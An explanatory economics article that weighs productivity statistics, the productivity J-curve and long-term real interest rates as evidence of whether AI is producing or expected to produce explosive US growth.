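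Productivity is a better measure of that. American businesses outside farming produced 2.1% more per hour in the third quarter of 2026 than a year before, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). In March, BLS put average growth since late 2019 at 2.2% a year, above the 1.5% of the 2007–2019 business cycle but close to the average since the Second World War. Single quarters are too erratic to show a trend. The annual rate was 5.2% in the third quarter of 2025 and 0.3% in the first quarter of 2026, according to BLS and Quartz (2026).

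Productivity can also rise because workers have more equipment. In *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence's Impact on Productivity Growth*, Sytsma (2025) finds that extra equipment and software per worker contributed about 0.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the 2010s and 0.9 points since 2023. A more skilled and experienced workforce contributed 0.2 and then 0.4 points. Total factor productivity improved only modestly. The comparison covers all equipment and software, not just AI, and does not show what caused the change, but it is consistent with an economy that is buying a lot of AI and has not yet gained much from using it.

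Only about a quarter of American firms use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026. In computing and publishing the share is above 60%. By a rough calculation, AI may have added little to output so far. Sytsma cites a study in which an AI assistant helped customer-service workers resolve 14% more problems an hour. If a quarter of all workers are in firms that use AI, and it makes them 14% more productive at a quarter of their work, national output would get a one-time rise of about 0.9%. Spread over three years, that is 0.3 percentage points a year, which would be very hard to spot in figures this erratic.

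### Why early gains may go unmeasured

GDP statistics can leave out some of the early benefits of a new technology. Statisticians count a new factory as investment, but when a company redesigns its work around AI and retrains its staff, they treat much of the spending as an ordinary running cost, even though the company may benefit for years.

Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each make one product a day. It assigns ten of them to reorganise production around AI for a year, so output falls to 90 a day and measured productivity falls by 10%. The next year all 100 are back at their usual jobs and make 115 products a day. Measured productivity rises by 28%, but the true improvement over the original method is 15%. Economists call this pattern the productivity J-curve, because measured productivity dips before it rises.

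The J-curve could hide a modest gain from AI, but hardly explosive growth. Unmeasured investment lowers measured growth only while it is rising as a share of GDP. To hide an extra 3 percentage points of growth every year for five years, that share would have to rise by about 15 percentage points. American spending on AI computing, which is much easier to measure, was less than 1% of GDP in 2025.

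### The interest-rate test

Investors have money at stake, so bond prices may contain information that surveys do not. In 2023 the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish proposed looking at long-term real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. Halperin later co-wrote the Karger survey.

People who expect to be much richer in 20 years have little reason to save now, since an extra dollar will matter less to them then. They would rather spend, or even borrow. When many people feel this way, borrowers have to offer higher interest to attract savings. In the standard model,

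*r* = *ρ* + *θ* × *g*

Here *r* is the real interest rate, *g* is the expected growth of consumption per person, *ρ* measures impatience, and *θ* measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. If *ρ* is 1% and *θ* is 1, expected growth of 2% gives a real interest rate of 3%, and expected growth of 30% gives 31%. People would save less if they expected AI to make them much richer or to kill everyone, so either expectation should raise real rates. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish found that long-term real rates tend to be higher when people expect faster growth.

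Thirty-year inflation-protected US government bonds paid about 1.5% above inflation when the test was proposed, and about 2.5% for most of 2025. The increase is consistent with faster growth, but large government deficits and the end of very low central-bank rates could also explain it. Khaleej Times reports that investors expect the Federal Reserve to raise its rate in December 2026 and again early in 2027. Those increases would be to a short-term rate and intended to control inflation, so they reveal little about growth in the 2040s.

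A real interest rate of 2.5% is clearly incompatible with investors being confident of explosive growth, but it is much weaker evidence about whether they think such growth is possible. Suppose the rate on a 30-year bond would be 2.5% if nobody expected explosive growth, and that such growth would make people so rich that they would hardly value the bond's payment. A 10% chance of explosive growth would then make the bond worth about 10% less today. Because that loss is spread over 30 years, it raises the annual interest rate only slightly.

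| Chance of explosive growth well before the bond matures | Increase in the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4 points |
| 20% | 0.8 points |
| 50% | 2.4 points |
| 90% | 8 points |

Investors could therefore give explosive growth a 10 or 20% chance, and no one could distinguish the effect on interest rates from that of government borrowing. The test also assumes that bond buyers would share in the growth. If they expected most of the gains to go to the owners of AI companies and feared for their own jobs, they might save more, which would push rates down.

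In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi examined American bond yields around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. In the standard model, this means investors either lowered their growth forecasts or became less worried, or less hopeful, about extreme outcomes. The AI models released in those years were far weaker than today's, so the result may not hold for recent releases.

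The level of interest rates does not show which bottleneck investors expect. A low rate could mean that they doubt AI will become capable enough, expect regulators to keep it out of most industries, or think electricity will run short. Comparing countries with different rules would not help much, because money moving between them tends to even out real rates. Changes in rates after legal news might be more revealing. If investors saw regulation as the main obstacle, long-term real rates should rise when a large country unexpectedly loosens its rules on building or licensing, and should barely move when a company releases a better model.
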